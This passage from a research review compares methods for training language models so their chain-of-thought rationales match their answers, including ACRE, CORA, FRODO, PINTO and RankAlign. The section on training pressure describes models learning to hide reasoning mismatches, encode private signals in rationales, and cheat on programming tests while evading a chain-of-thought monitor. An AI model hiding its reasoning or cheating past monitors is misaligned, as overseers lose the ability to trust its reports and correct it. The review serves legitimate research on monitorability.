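| Consistent but wrong | yes | yes | 0 (−1.00) | 0 (−0.96) | 0 (−0.58) |
| Mismatched and wrong | no | yes | 0 (−1.00) | 0 (−0.96) | 0 (−0.58) |
| Group mean | | | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.25 |

If the reward depends only on the answer, training reinforces a correct answer equally whether its rationale is sound or doesn't match it. *Agon* (2026) points out that such a reward also encourages padding, because each restart or change of mind in a rationale gives the model another chance to reach the right answer, and the extra text doesn't lower the reward.

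The bonus raises the mean reward to 0.625, but the mismatched response is still above the mean, so training reinforces that response. The bonus would have to exceed 2, twice the reward for a correct answer, to push the mismatched response below the mean. Rewarding only the sound response lowers the mean to 0.25 and discourages the mismatched one, but a correct answer with a bad rationale then gets the same reward as a wrong answer. On a hard question where no response is sound, every reward is zero and the model learns nothing.

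*OS-Oracle* (2025) uses the additive approach to train a model that judges actions on a computer screen. During GRPO training, the model sometimes gave reasons why an action was correct and then judged it wrong. To correct this, the paper uses a weighted sum of rewards for accuracy, format and agreement between the reasons and the judgement. A response receives the agreement reward even when its judgement is wrong, so the consistent but wrong response in the example would receive it too.

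### ACRE: shuffling the options

In *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary GRPO with their own method, ACRE, on multiple-choice questions about images and videos. They started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model already trained on written rationales through supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

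They measured consistency in two ways. The chain-of-thought and answer consistency rate (CACR) is the share of responses for which GPT-4o-mini judges that the answer fits the rationale. The option shuffling consistency rate (OSCR) is the share of questions on which the model gives the same answer again when it keeps its rationale but sees the options in a new order.

| | Video accuracy | Maths accuracy | CACR, MathVista | CACR, MMVU | OSCR, MMVU | OSCR, TempCompass |
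|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 61.1 | 56.8 | 85.2 | 82.3 | 31.4 | 5.9 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 61.5 | 58.3 | 81.3 | 79.7 | 49.8 | 10.4 |
| SFT, then ACRE | 63.7 | 59.8 | 87.5 | 82.8 | 74.6 | 17.3 |

The accuracies are averages over three video benchmarks and two maths benchmarks. GRPO raised both averages slightly but lowered CACR by 3.9 points on MathVista (maths questions about images) and 2.6 on MMVU (questions about videos). Human experts also found a decline, but they checked only 50 responses per dataset, so the drop from 88% to 82% on MathVista is a difference of three responses.

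GRPO, however, raised OSCR. Rationales often end with a phrase like "thus the answer is (C)", so if the correct option moves from C to A, a model that copies the letter picks a different option. Huang and colleagues blame this habit for the low scores after SFT. Their explanation fits the 5.9% score, which is far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. These models were following the rationale's last line too literally. A model that ignored the rationale and answered from the video would pick the same option both times and pass the shuffling test. A higher OSCR therefore shows that a model depends less on the option letters, which doesn't mean it depends more on the reasoning.

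ACRE uses the shuffling test during training. It adds a consistency reward to GRPO's usual rewards for correctness and format, with four possible values:

| Answers before and after shuffling | Added reward |
|---|---|
| Both correct | 1 |
| Exactly one correct | 0.9 |
| The same wrong answer twice | 0.3 |
| Two different wrong answers | 0 |

With the values that worked best, and a base reward of 1 for a correct answer, a response gets 2.0 if its answer stays correct after shuffling and 1.9 if it becomes wrong, so the penalty for instability is only 0.1. The larger change is for a response that is wrong at first but right after shuffling, which now gets 0.9 instead of nothing. This protects good reasoning that ended on the wrong letter. On MMVU, Huang and colleagues found that 18.4% of responses from Video-R1-7B, another GRPO-trained model, combined correct reasoning with a wrong answer,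 while only 2.5% combined wrong reasoning with a correct answer.

ACRE beat GRPO by 2.2 points on video and 1.5 on maths. Most of the video gain came from MMVU, where accuracy rose from 60.8% to 65.6%. The researchers also used MMVU accuracy to compare reward values, so that gain may be somewhat inflated. Still, every reported setting scored at least 62.9% on MMVU, above GRPO. The second answer needs no new rationale, and in one comparison it raised training time by 24%, from 4.5 to 5.6 GPU hours.

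### CORA: a learned judge of consistency

Shuffling only works for multiple-choice questions. In *CORA*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) instead train a classifier to judge consistency, which also works for open-ended answers. They first collected about 719,000 responses from four Qwen models at early, middle and late stages of GRPO training, and had GPT-5 label each one. Mismatches between the rationale and the answer persisted throughout training and often became more common. In these cases, the answer was right more often than the rationale's conclusion.

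This is the reverse of the pattern in Video-R1-7B, where sound reasoning with a wrong answer was much more common. The models, tasks and judges differed, so there may be no general rule about whether to trust the rationale or the answer during training.

The classifier treats consistency as natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. The question and rationale form the premise, and "The final answer is: …" is the hypothesis. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned ModernBERT, a small text encoder, on part of a balanced sample of about 90,000 labelled responses. Its labels matched GPT-5's on 87% of the held-out responses, but it missed almost a quarter of the inconsistent maths responses. During GRPO, the classifier's estimated probability that a response is consistent serves as the reward.

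Adding this probability to the correctness reward causes a problem late in training, when all the responses in a group may be correct. Suppose their consistency scores are 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.85. Correctness no longer varies, so dividing by the standard deviation turns these small differences into advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. CORA therefore normalises the two rewards separately:

advantage = α × normalised task reward + β × normalised consistency reward

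The task reward covers correctness and format. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, α was 1 and β was 0.05 or 0.5, depending on the training data. The advantages in this example shrink to ±0.71 when β is 0.5 and to ±0.07 when β is 0.05.

In the Poseidon example, a perfect classifier would give the four responses consistency scores of 1, 0, 1 and 0. With β at 0.5, their advantages would be +1.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. CORA would still reinforce the second response, which is mismatched, though less than the first, which is sound.

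Cao and colleagues also multiply the consistency reward by a weight, which they gradually reduce on two of the three training sets. In the printed formula, this weight multiplies the standard deviation too, so it almost cancels out. Unless their code applies the weight after normalisation, reducing it has little effect until they switch the reward off.

The table gives accuracy for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with the percentage of mismatched responses in brackets.

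| | GRPO | Consistency reward simply added | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVBench (visual perception) | 77.8 (8.1) | 76.1 (1.2) | 78.2 (7.4) |
| MathVision | 13.0 (15.8) | 14.1 (10.6) | 17.0 (8.3) |
| MathVista | 67.9 (9.9) | 68.1 (0.5) | 69.3 (6.5) |
| PuzzleVQA | 76.1 (16.3) | 75.3 (0.6) | 76.6 (3.4) |
| AlgoPuzzleVQA | 31.3 (12.5) | 30.8 (3.3) | 31.8 (2.5) |

Adding the rewards together nearly eliminated mismatches on three benchmarks, but CORA was more accurate on all five. Across all four models, CORA reduced mismatches in 17 of 20 comparisons and raised accuracy in 15. Most of the failures were in the smaller models. With Qwen2-VL-2B on MathVision, accuracy fell from 15.4% to 11.7% and mismatches rose from 47.0% to 54.8%. On PuzzleVQA, the same model's accuracy rose by 12 points while essentially all of its responses remained mismatched. Accuracy can therefore improve a great deal without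 any gain in consistency, although Cao and colleagues suggest that fewer mismatches go with higher accuracy.

On PuzzleVQA, the share of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's responses that were correct but mismatched fell from 12.9% to 2.9%, and the share that were both correct and consistent rose by a similar amount. The model gave about as many correct answers as before, but its rationales matched them more often. On MathVision, most of the added consistency came with wrong answers. Correct and consistent responses rose by 6.4 points, while wrong but consistent ones rose by 23.6.

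Replacing the classifier with GPT-4o-mini further lowered the mismatch rate on CVBench, from 7.4% to 6.0%, but also lowered accuracy by 2.9 points. Cao and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o-mini's own knowledge influenced its scores. They tested only one model and one training set, so stronger judges may not be worse in general.

### Checking against documents, programs and images

In the experiments on answering from documents described earlier, Sim and colleagues also used the same kind of inference to check whether the cited documents supported the answer, though this check didn't cover the rationale. A correct statement earned 0.5, plus another 0.5 if its citation was correct or minus 0.5 if it wasn't. Their full method raised an overall score for correctness, refusals and citations by an average of 11.5 points in models that write rationales and 7.0 points in models that don't.

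Programs allow a stricter check. Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning*, train models to predict a program's output by working through it block by block and recording the value of each variable. Running the program gives the true values. The reward is

reward = process reward + (answer reward, only if every block is correct)

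Each part of the reward is worth up to 2, and blocks after the first error earn nothing. If a program has four equally weighted blocks and the model makes a mistake in the third, the total reward is 1 instead of 4, even if the final answer is right. Withholding the answer reward resembles rewarding only the sound response in the Poseidon example, except that the blocks before the error still earn a reward.

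The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 82.6% on three benchmarks, compared with 79.2% for the best rival method. Removing the condition on the answer reward lowered the score by only 0.22 points in a version without the method's special sampling. The reward checks only the code and the recorded values, so the free-text reasoning between them could still be wrong or irrelevant.

A consistency reward may not always be necessary. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained four models to judge whether an image is persuasive for a given message. For SFT, larger models wrote rationales after seeing the correct label, so nearly all the rationales supported it. Averaged over the four models, consistency was about 7 points higher after SFT on these rationales than after GRPO that rewarded only the answer.

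That comparison favours SFT, because the GRPO version didn't use the larger models' rationales and applied its loss only to the answer's tokens. Consistency also didn't make the models depend more on the evidence. When the researchers edited an image to weaken the evidence a rationale had cited, confidence in the answer fell less often in both trained versions than in the untrained model.

### Rewarding rationales that predict behaviour

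A reward can also depend on whether the rationale helps someone predict how the model will behave on other inputs, as in counterfactual simulation training. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, add a cue to a question, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours one of the answers. A simulator reads this question, the model's rationale and its answer, then predicts what the model would answer without the cue. The rationale succeeds if the prediction is right.

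The model may still defer to the professor, but its rationale then has to state this. If the cue made no difference, the rationale shouldn't state that it did.

When a rationale fails, the model rewrites it to state the cue's influence. The loss then raises the probability of successful rationales and lowers that of failed ones:

loss = −R log P(successful response) − 0.4 × R log(1 − P(failed response))

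R gives more weight to rationales that help or mislead the simulator. Unlike a ranking loss, this formula depends on more than the gap between two scores. The probability of a whole rationale is so close to zero that the last term would have almost no effect, so the training presumably applies that term token by token.

Hase and Potts measure success on cues with the geometric mean of two rates: how often the simulator detects that a cue changed the answer, and how often it correctly predicts that a cue didn't. Their training cues changed the answers of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, about 35% of the time, so a simulator that always predicted "no influence" would be right about 65% of the time but score zero.

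Training raised this score by about 35 points. On more general changes, such as asking about a different mixture or replacing "most" with "least", the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. There was no comparable improvement when the cue was against an answer instead of for one. The model seems to have learned mainly to report one kind of influence, rather than to explain itself more faithfully in general.

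### Rewards compared with ranking losses

Consistency rewards usually need more computation than ranking losses. GRPO has to generate a new group of responses for every question it trains on, while a ranking loss can reuse pairs prepared once. CORA also needed labels from GPT-5 before reinforcement learning could begin, although its classifier needs much less computation to run than a large language model.

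Some rewards don't need a judge. ACRE compares the model's answers with each other and with the correct answer, and Qin and colleagues run the program. When a reward uses a judge, the judge's errors become part of the training signal, and as the model improves during training, it may produce more outputs that the judge scores incorrectly. FRODO's ranking loss needs no judge but relies on labelled rationales, some of which are labelled incorrectly.

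The main advantage of rewards is that they can score the entire response the model writes, so they can penalise mismatches that a loss on a single answer probability would miss, such as those in the experiments with repeated challenges. But a single reward for hundreds of tokens doesn't identify which token caused the problem. A ranking loss on the answer is more precise, but it doesn't directly determine what the rationale contains.

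### Training pressure on the rationale

The main objection to these rewards also stems from the model's control over the text, because the model can learn to hide a mismatch without fixing its cause. A visible mismatch is evidence that the rationale doesn't fully account for the answer. Suppose a model answers "no" to the Poseidon question through a shortcut and writes a rationale for "yes". A consistency reward may teach it to write about the sea and the forge instead while still using the shortcut. The response would then look more consistent but give readers less evidence of how the model reached its answer.

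CORA's results on PuzzleVQA, where the rationales came to fit the answers while accuracy hardly changed, are compatible with this, but equally with the model having learned to reason properly.

OpenAI's stated practice, as of September 2026, is to keep chains of thought away from automated graders during training.

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) reply that leaving rationales alone doesn't keep them informative. Training already shapes rationales to help produce high-reward outputs, and other pressures, such as rewards for brevity, can remove information a reader needs. They therefore propose a separate training stage that makes rationales more informative without using a judge.

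Their reward compares how likely an output is after its own rationale with its average probability after all the rationales in the group:

reward = (log P(output | question, own rationale) − log of the average P(output | question, each rationale in the group)) / output length

In the Poseidon example, suppose "no" has a probability of 0.95 after each of the two rationales that support it and 0.05 after each of the other two, for an average of 0.50. The sound response gets a reward of log(0.95/0.50) = 0.64, and the mismatched one gets log(0.05/0.50) = −2.30. If the model ignored its rationales, every reward would be zero. FRODO also compares one answer's scores under different rationales, but here the reward's gradient changes only how the model writes its rationales.

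For short answers, a model that follows its rationales can get the same reward as one that ignores them. If all four rationales support "no" and the model follows each of them, the probabilities are all the same and the reward is zero, as it is for a model that ignores its rationales.

A model could also raise the reward by inventing a private code, in which certain words in the rationale signal certain outputs. To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues penalise changes to the outputs that follow a given rationale. They tested the method on a model they had trained to cheat on programming tests while hiding this from a monitor that read its rationales.

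| | Cheating solutions | Genuinely correct solutions | Cheats the monitor caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Reward alone | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Reward with penalty | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

With the penalty, about 17% of solutions were undetected cheats, compared with 85% before. Most of this drop came from less cheating rather than better detection. Anwar and colleagues expect both effects. In their view, a rationale can reveal what the model was already doing, or training can replace the behaviour along with the rationale.

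The starting model supports the objection, because training against a monitor had taught it to hide its cheating. The reply is strongest for rewards that don't judge the rationale's text, since they give the model no particular judge to evade. It is a weaker defense of CORA, whose classifier rewards rationales for how they read. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't learn to hide its reasoning selectively. But in a test on science questions, their training did not meaningfully increase the model's ability to control what its rationales contained, once they accounted for length.

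## Whether consistency training carries over to new tasks and domains

Most of the gains so far come from tests on the datasets that supplied the training questions. Users ask about other things, so it matters what the model learned in training. A reader trained with FRODO's losses might have learned to base its answers on rationales in general, or something narrower, such as choosing the option whose words appear in the rationale. That shortcut would work on most multiple-choice datasets but not on yes/no questions, whose rationales need not contain the word "yes" or "no".

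### What is new and what carries over

A test can differ from training in several ways. A new dataset has the same kind of question from another source, as when a model trained on OpenBookQA's science questions is tested on QASC. A new task changes what the model must do, for example from judging a tweet's sentiment to naming a news story's topic. A new explanation style changes the explanation's form, for example from a list of words to a rewritten sentence. A new domain changes the subject, for example from school science to law. Many tests change more than one of these.

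Accuracy and consistency can also move in opposite directions. Suppose a reader learns to follow its rationales on science questions, where the writer is right 90% of the time, and then moves to law, where the writer is right 50% of the time. If the reader still follows every rationale, its consistency has carried over fully, but its accuracy is 50%. A reader that answers from the question alone might get 60%. Higher accuracy in a new domain is therefore weak evidence of consistency, and can even be a sign that the model has stopped using its rationales.

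The table lists the main tests. In two of the studies, the explanations are words from the input instead of free text. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, trained models to identify the word that most affected their answer. Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022), in *UNIREX*, trained classifiers to depend on the words their explanations highlight.

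| Study | Ranking loss | What is new in the test | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul and colleagues, FRODO | Yes | Dataset and task | Accuracy |
| Wang and colleagues, PINTO | No | Dataset | Accuracy |
| Rodriguez and colleagues, RankAlign | Yes | Words, prompts and task | Agreement, without rationales |
| Doi and colleagues | No | Task, number of words and style | Faithfulness |
| Chan and colleagues, UNIREX | Yes | Dataset and task | Faithfulness |
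| Hase and Potts, counterfactual simulation training | No | Kind of change to the question | Whether rationales predict behaviour |
| Huang and colleagues, ACRE | No | Dataset at most | Accuracy and consistency |
| Cao and colleagues, CORA | No | Dataset at most | Accuracy and consistency |

### FRODO on StrategyQA

Paul and colleagues trained T5-3B on one of two multiple-choice science datasets and tested it on StrategyQA's yes/no questions. After training on OpenBookQA, the ordinary pipeline was 67.6% accurate and FRODO 69.4%. After training on QASC, they scored 53.2% and 56.2%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

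These gains of 1.8 and 3.0 points are much smaller than the 17 points that FRODO gained from training on StrategyQA itself. But the 17-point gain may be misleading because its baseline was probably too weak. The ordinary pipeline scored 65.1% on StrategyQA after training on it, but 67.6% after training on OpenBookQA, and a model should normally do better on a dataset it has trained on.

The results also don't show that consistency carried over, because they report only accuracy. FRODO trains both the writer and the reader, and a writer that produces better rationales would raise accuracy even if the reader used them no more than before. Paul and colleagues measured the indirect effect on StrategyQA and QuaRel, but they don't report it for the models trained on another dataset. They also don't report how FRODO performs on a new dataset when trained without the ranking loss, so the ranking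 loss may have contributed nothing to these gains.

### PINTO on five pairs of datasets

The tests of PINTO include a better control, the same pipeline trained without its second loss, which lowers the reader's confidence when its rationale is damaged. Wang and colleagues trained each version on one multiple-choice dataset and tested it on another, with four random seeds (different random starting points for training). The accuracies below are for a T5-base reader, and the last column gives the gain from the second loss with a bigger reader, RoBERTa-Large.

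| Training and test datasets | No rationales | Without second loss | PINTO | Gain, T5-base | Gain, RoBERTa-Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, then OpenBookQA | 32.05 | 31.05 | 34.90 | 3.85 | −0.30 |
| CommonsenseQA, then QASC | 39.17 | 40.04 | 42.25 | 2.21 | 1.08 |
| OpenBookQA, then CommonsenseQA | 24.87 | 25.37 | 27.66 | 2.29 | 0.33 |
| QASC, then CommonsenseQA | 45.74 | 47.71 | 48.03 | 0.32 | 1.35 |
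| QASC, then OpenBookQA | 34.90 | 34.50 | 35.75 | 1.25 | 5.00 |

The average gain is 2.0 points for T5-base and 1.5 for RoBERTa-Large, about the same as PINTO's gains on the datasets it trained on. Given the variation between seeds, T5-base's gains in the first three rows are probably real, but the two after training on QASC could be due to chance. Individual gains also depend heavily on the reader model, and the pair with the largest gain for T5-base shows a small loss for RoBERTa-Large.

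In these tests, only the model that answers from the rationales faced unfamiliar questions. PINTO's frozen model, which generates the rationales, gets worked examples for each dataset, presumably including the one used for the test. Accuracy was also low in absolute terms. After training on OpenBookQA, PINTO with T5-base was 27.66% accurate on CommonsenseQA, where guessing would give 20%.

Wang and colleagues take the gains as confirmation that faithful use of rationales helps a model generalise, but one of their own baselines casts doubt on this. The baseline randomly hides the question during training so that the answering model has to rely on the rationale. On OpenBookQA, it had an LAS of 18.8, compared with 18.0 for PINTO and 17.0 for the ordinary pipeline. But when transferred from OpenBookQA to CommonsenseQA, it was only 23.0% accurate, compared with 25.4% for the ordinary pipeline.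 Greater reliance on rationales in training, at least as measured by LAS, did not improve accuracy on the new dataset.

The gains could instead come from the softened targets in PINTO's second loss. Softening targets is a common way to keep a model from becoming overconfident, and it may help on new data whether or not the model uses its rationales. Training a version with softened targets and intact rationales would test this explanation.

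### Changing the writer or the reader

Wang and colleagues report LAS for four rationale writers on CommonsenseQA, but not for the new datasets. The table shows how much PINTO's second loss added to LAS for each writer.

| Writer | Parameters | Gain in accuracy | Gain in LAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| GPT-NeoX | 20 billion | 2.2 | 5.5 |
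| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 1.9 | 0.6 |

PINTO's accuracy gain holds for every writer, but its LAS gain is large only for GPT-NeoX, the writer in the main experiments. Even with GPT-NeoX, LAS on CommonsenseQA fell by 0.1 when the reader was RoBERTa-Large. PINTO's clearest improvement in consistency therefore appears with only one combination of writer, reader and dataset. If the improvement doesn't hold for other models on the same questions, there is little reason to expect it to carry over to a new subject.

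If one model's rationale leads another model to the same answer, the text contains enough information to steer a reader towards that answer. Like a good simulation score, this doesn't show how the first model reached its answer. It also doesn't show that training has carried over, since two untrained models could agree in this way. Nor does disagreement show that training has failed to carry over, because a model can rely on its own rationales more than on another model's, as ChatGPT seemed to do when it received GPT-4's rationales for StrategyQA.

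### RankAlign on new words, prompts and tasks

The tests of RankAlign measure agreement directly, again as the correlation between the generator's and the validator's scores, but they involve no rationales.

RankAlign's gains carried over to words it was not trained on. The category dataset has only 44 categories, and Rodriguez and colleagues held out ten for testing, including vehicles, tools and musical instruments. On these, RankAlign raised Gemma-2-2B's correlation from 81.8 to 92.3. In a stricter test, where the training and test questions shared neither categories nor items, the correlation rose from 75.9 to 93.3, close to the 94.2 on an ordinary random split. Of these studies, this test comes closest to changing the subject while keeping the task the same. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 82.2 in the stricter test, but its correlation among right answers alone fell from 53.0 to 4.0.

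RankAlign also helped when the prompts changed. Across three rewordings of the generator's and validator's prompts, it raised the correlation from 78.0 to 92.0, from 68.4 to 80.3, and from 53.6 to 76.6. Training on right answers alone raised the correlation among wrong answers from 45.1 to 71.4, while training on both right and wrong answers raised it to 89.0.

New tasks were harder. The table shows the change in correlation when a model trains on one task and takes a test on another.

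| Training task | Model | Hypernymy | SWORDS | LAMBADA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernymy | Gemma-2-2B | – | 13.4 | −10.9 | 19.7 |
| Hypernymy | Llama-3.2-3B | – | 11.8 | 0.5 | 11.9 |
| SWORDS | Gemma-2-2B | 4.5 | – | 7.8 | 17.6 |
| SWORDS | Llama-3.2-3B | 6.5 | – | 0.6 | 14.6 |
| LAMBADA | Gemma-2-2B | −6.8 | −26.5 | – | −21.4 |
| LAMBADA | Llama-3.2-3B | −0.6 | −5.7 | – | −15.5 |
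| TriviaQA | Gemma-2-2B | −20.3 | −18.6 | 1.9 | – |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.2-3B | −0.3 | 15.3 | −0.6 | – |

The correlation rose in 13 of these 24 cases, and the average change was almost exactly zero. Whether agreement carried over depended mostly on the training task. Training on categories or synonyms raised agreement in 11 of 12 cases, while training on LAMBADA, where the model predicts the last word of a passage, lowered it in all six. Training on either of these word-meaning tasks improved agreement on trivia for both models, but training on trivia lowered agreement on the word-meaning tasks in three of four cases.

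Rodriguez and colleagues write that RankAlign generalises well from categories and synonyms, which fits the table. They also write that training on LAMBADA and TriviaQA transfers on Llama, but this is hard to accept because the Llama model trained on LAMBADA did worse on every other task, and the one trained on TriviaQA improved clearly only on SWORDS. They attribute the failures to these two tasks being harder and less targeted. They also suspected that the lack of wrong answers in the training data was a cause, but adding some made little difference.

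Gains in agreement can carry over to a new task without the damage seen on the training task. RankAlign reduced Gemma-2-2B's generator to about chance on SWORDS, but the same training left the generator's accuracy on categories intact (83.7% before and 85.1% after). The validator's ROC on categories fell from 97.0 to 91.5. Llama-3.2-3B had no such loss, and its correlation rose from 78.5 to 85.0, higher than with any alternative method trained on the same task.

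### Faithfulness training with single words

Doi and colleagues tested whether an explanation identifies a word that the model's answer depended on. They used two sizes of Tulu-2, an open model based on Llama 2, and three tasks: judging the sentiment of tweets (Sentiment140), deciding whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) and sorting news by topic (AGNews). The model answers before explaining, so the explanation can describe what caused the answer but not influence it.

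To build training data, they blanked out each word of a text in turn and measured

influence of a word = P(model's answer | text) − P(model's answer | text with that word blanked out)

The researchers used the most influential word to build explanations in three styles. For "I hate waking up early", which the model labels as negative, the attribution style gives the word "hate", the redaction style repeats the sentence with "hate" blanked out, and the counterfactual style replaces "hate" with a word such as "love". They then fine-tuned the model, without a ranking loss, on 50,000 of these explanations mixed with some of its original training data.

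An explanation counts as faithful if the edit it implies changes the model's answer in a fresh session. The table shows what share of the 13-billion-parameter model's explanations were faithful before and after training on the same task and style.

| Style | Sentiment140 | SNLI | AGNews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 0.140 to 0.255 | 0.177 to 0.299 | 0.185 to 0.281 |
| Redaction | 0.110 to 0.204 | 0.317 to 0.306 | 0.149 to 0.265 |
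| Counterfactual | 0.303 to 0.595 | 0.243 to 0.192 | 0.049 to 0.417 |

The scores are low partly because many answers don't depend on a single word. Even the attribution explanations built for training on Sentiment140 passed the test only 30.4% of the time. Training on the correct labels instead of explanations left the attribution score on Sentiment140 at 0.141, so familiarity with the dataset doesn't explain the gain.

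Attribution training carried over to new tasks. After training on Sentiment140, the larger model's score rose by 0.072 on SNLI and 0.044 on AGNews. Training directly on those tasks raised it by 0.122 and 0.096, so training on Sentiment140 gave roughly three-fifths of the direct-training gain on SNLI and just under half on AGNews. The redaction and counterfactual styles transferred poorly. Doi and colleagues don't explain the difference, but producing an edited text requires knowing how the new task's texts are written, while naming a word doesn't.

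Gains carried over between styles of rationale. A model trained only to name the decisive word in a tweet also became better at blanking it out and at replacing it. This transfer is notable because naming the word supports the model's answer, while replacing it supports a different one. The model trained on tweets often named "not", "hate" and "love" in tweets, but "Iraq", "Google" and "Stocks" in news stories, so it hadn't just memorised a list of emotional words.

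The attribution score rose from 0.234 to 0.435 on Sentiment140 when the model could use any number of words in its explanation. Longer explanations have an advantage because removing more words is more likely to change the answer. When Doi and colleagues compared explanations of equal length, only the attribution style improved consistently.

The measure also makes a model with unstable answers appear more faithful, because its answers will change whatever word is removed. Training on attributions lowered the larger model's classification accuracy from 81.4% to 65.3% on SNLI and from 81.5% to 59.7% on AGNews, although the paper describes the drops as not significant. Instability can't fully explain the faithfulness scores, because the smaller model's score went down even though its accuracy on AGNews also fell sharply (from 75.0% to 53.2%). Still, removing a random word from each text would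 show how often answers change for no good reason.

The study also leaves out responses that broke the instructions, and a few of its comparisons between styles use fewer than 50 responses. Each experiment ran only once. With 5,000 test texts, gains of 0.072 and 0.044 are too large to be explained by the choice of texts, but a second training run might produce different gains.

### An earlier use of the hinge loss

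UNIREX shows that a ranking loss for this purpose predates FRODO. Its explanations highlight the words in a text that matter most for a classifier's answer. The training uses two measures of faithfulness:

comprehensiveness = P(answer | full text) − P(answer | text without the highlighted words)

sufficiency = P(answer | full text) − P(answer | highlighted words alone)

Comprehensiveness should be high and sufficiency low. To train for the first, Chan and colleagues take the cross-entropy on the full text minus the cross-entropy without the highlighted words, and stop the result from falling below −m. Adding m and rearranging gives

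loss = max(0, m − (log P(correct answer | full text) − log P(correct answer | text without the highlighted words)))

This is the hinge loss applied to one answer under two inputs, as in FRODO's reader, except that the second input lacks part of the question's text instead of containing a different rationale.

Chan and colleagues tested these explanations on five additional datasets and report that their faithfulness carried over to datasets and tasks outside training, an encouraging precedent for the loss. But a highlighted word is part of the input, so a classifier can't ignore it as easily as a model can ignore a free-text rationale added to a question it can already interpret.

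Their experiments also suggest that gains may not carry over from one measure to another, even on familiar data. A version of the model trained for comprehensiveness alone scored 0.350 on comprehensiveness, compared with 0.302 for a version trained for both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. But its sufficiency score was much worse, at 0.310 compared with 0.113 (lower is better). A study that trains and tests on the same measure of faithfulness can therefore overstate how general the improvement is.

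### Recent tests with free-text rationales

Evidence of transfer is weaker for free-text rationales. Counterfactual simulation training mainly helped with the kind of cue used in training, and its benefits carried over only slightly to other changes in the question.

ACRE and CORA measured consistency on several benchmarks, and both mostly improved it. The training and the benchmarks all consisted of questions about images or videos, so the results show at most that consistency carries over to new datasets. Neither method uses a ranking loss on prepared pairs, so the results don't show whether consistency trained with such a loss carries over.

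### What an adequate test would need

A direct test could evaluate FRODO's reader, which was trained on science questions, on multiple-choice questions about law or medicine, so that the subject changes but the format doesn't. A second test could then switch to yes/no questions, where the reader can't succeed by copying an option from the rationale.

The control should be a reader trained with FRODO's cross-entropy and counterfactual losses but without the ranking loss. It would be trained on the same supporting and counterfactual rationales as the reader with all three losses, so a difference between them would have to come from the ranking loss. Comparing FRODO with an ordinary pipeline can't isolate the ranking loss's effect, because the ordinary pipeline isn't trained on counterfactual rationales.

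Accuracy isn't enough, so the test would also replace each rationale with one that supports another option and record whether the answer follows. Both readers should get identical rationales, which removes any difference between writers. To keep differences in accuracy from distorting the result, the comparison should cover only questions that both readers answer correctly with the supporting rationale:

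following rate = share of these questions where the answer switches to the option that the new rationale supports

Some of these switches could still be uninformative. Testing each reader with irrelevant rationales would show how often it changes its answer without a reason, and testing it with rationales that don't name an option would show whether it can do more than copy an answer. Rationales with detectable errors belong in a separate set.

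Questions in a new domain may also require more steps, which could affect measured consistency. Paul and colleagues found that replacing the rationale lowered Llama-3-70B's accuracy by 66.9 points on two-step mathematics problems but by 37.5 points on six-step ones. For ChatGPT, the drop shrank from 65.6 to 21 points. The models may have had fewer right answers to lose on the longer problems, which are harder. Still, a model that looks inconsistent in law might just be having trouble with longer rationales. Comparing rationales of similar length would help to distinguish inconsistency from difficulty with length.

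The gain in the new domain should then appear next to the gain in the old one:

share carried over = gain from the ranking loss in the new domain / gain from the ranking loss in the training domain

This ratio is useful only if its denominator is reasonably large. On QuaRel, for example, FRODO's ranking loss raised the indirect effect by only 0.6 points, and dividing by that would make the ratio nearly meaningless.

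Detecting small effects also takes many questions and several training runs. Suppose the following rate is 60% without the ranking loss and 65% with it. With 500 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 3 points if we treat the two sets of answers as independent, so a 5-point gain could easily be chance. With 2,000 questions, the standard error is about 1.5 points. Variation between runs adds to this error. In the PINTO experiments on new datasets, accuracy typically varied by 1 to 1.5 points between seeds. If FRODO varied by 1.5 points, the standard error for a comparison with three seeds on each side would be about 1.2 points, and its 1.8-point gain after training on OpenBookQA would be hard to distinguish from noise.

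Part of this test would have taken little extra work. Paul and colleagues had already trained FRODO and the ordinary pipeline on OpenBookQA and QASC, and they had counterfactual rationales from GPT-4 for StrategyQA. Giving those rationales to the trained models would have shown whether reliance on the rationale carried over to a new dataset. Only the version without the ranking loss might have needed more training.
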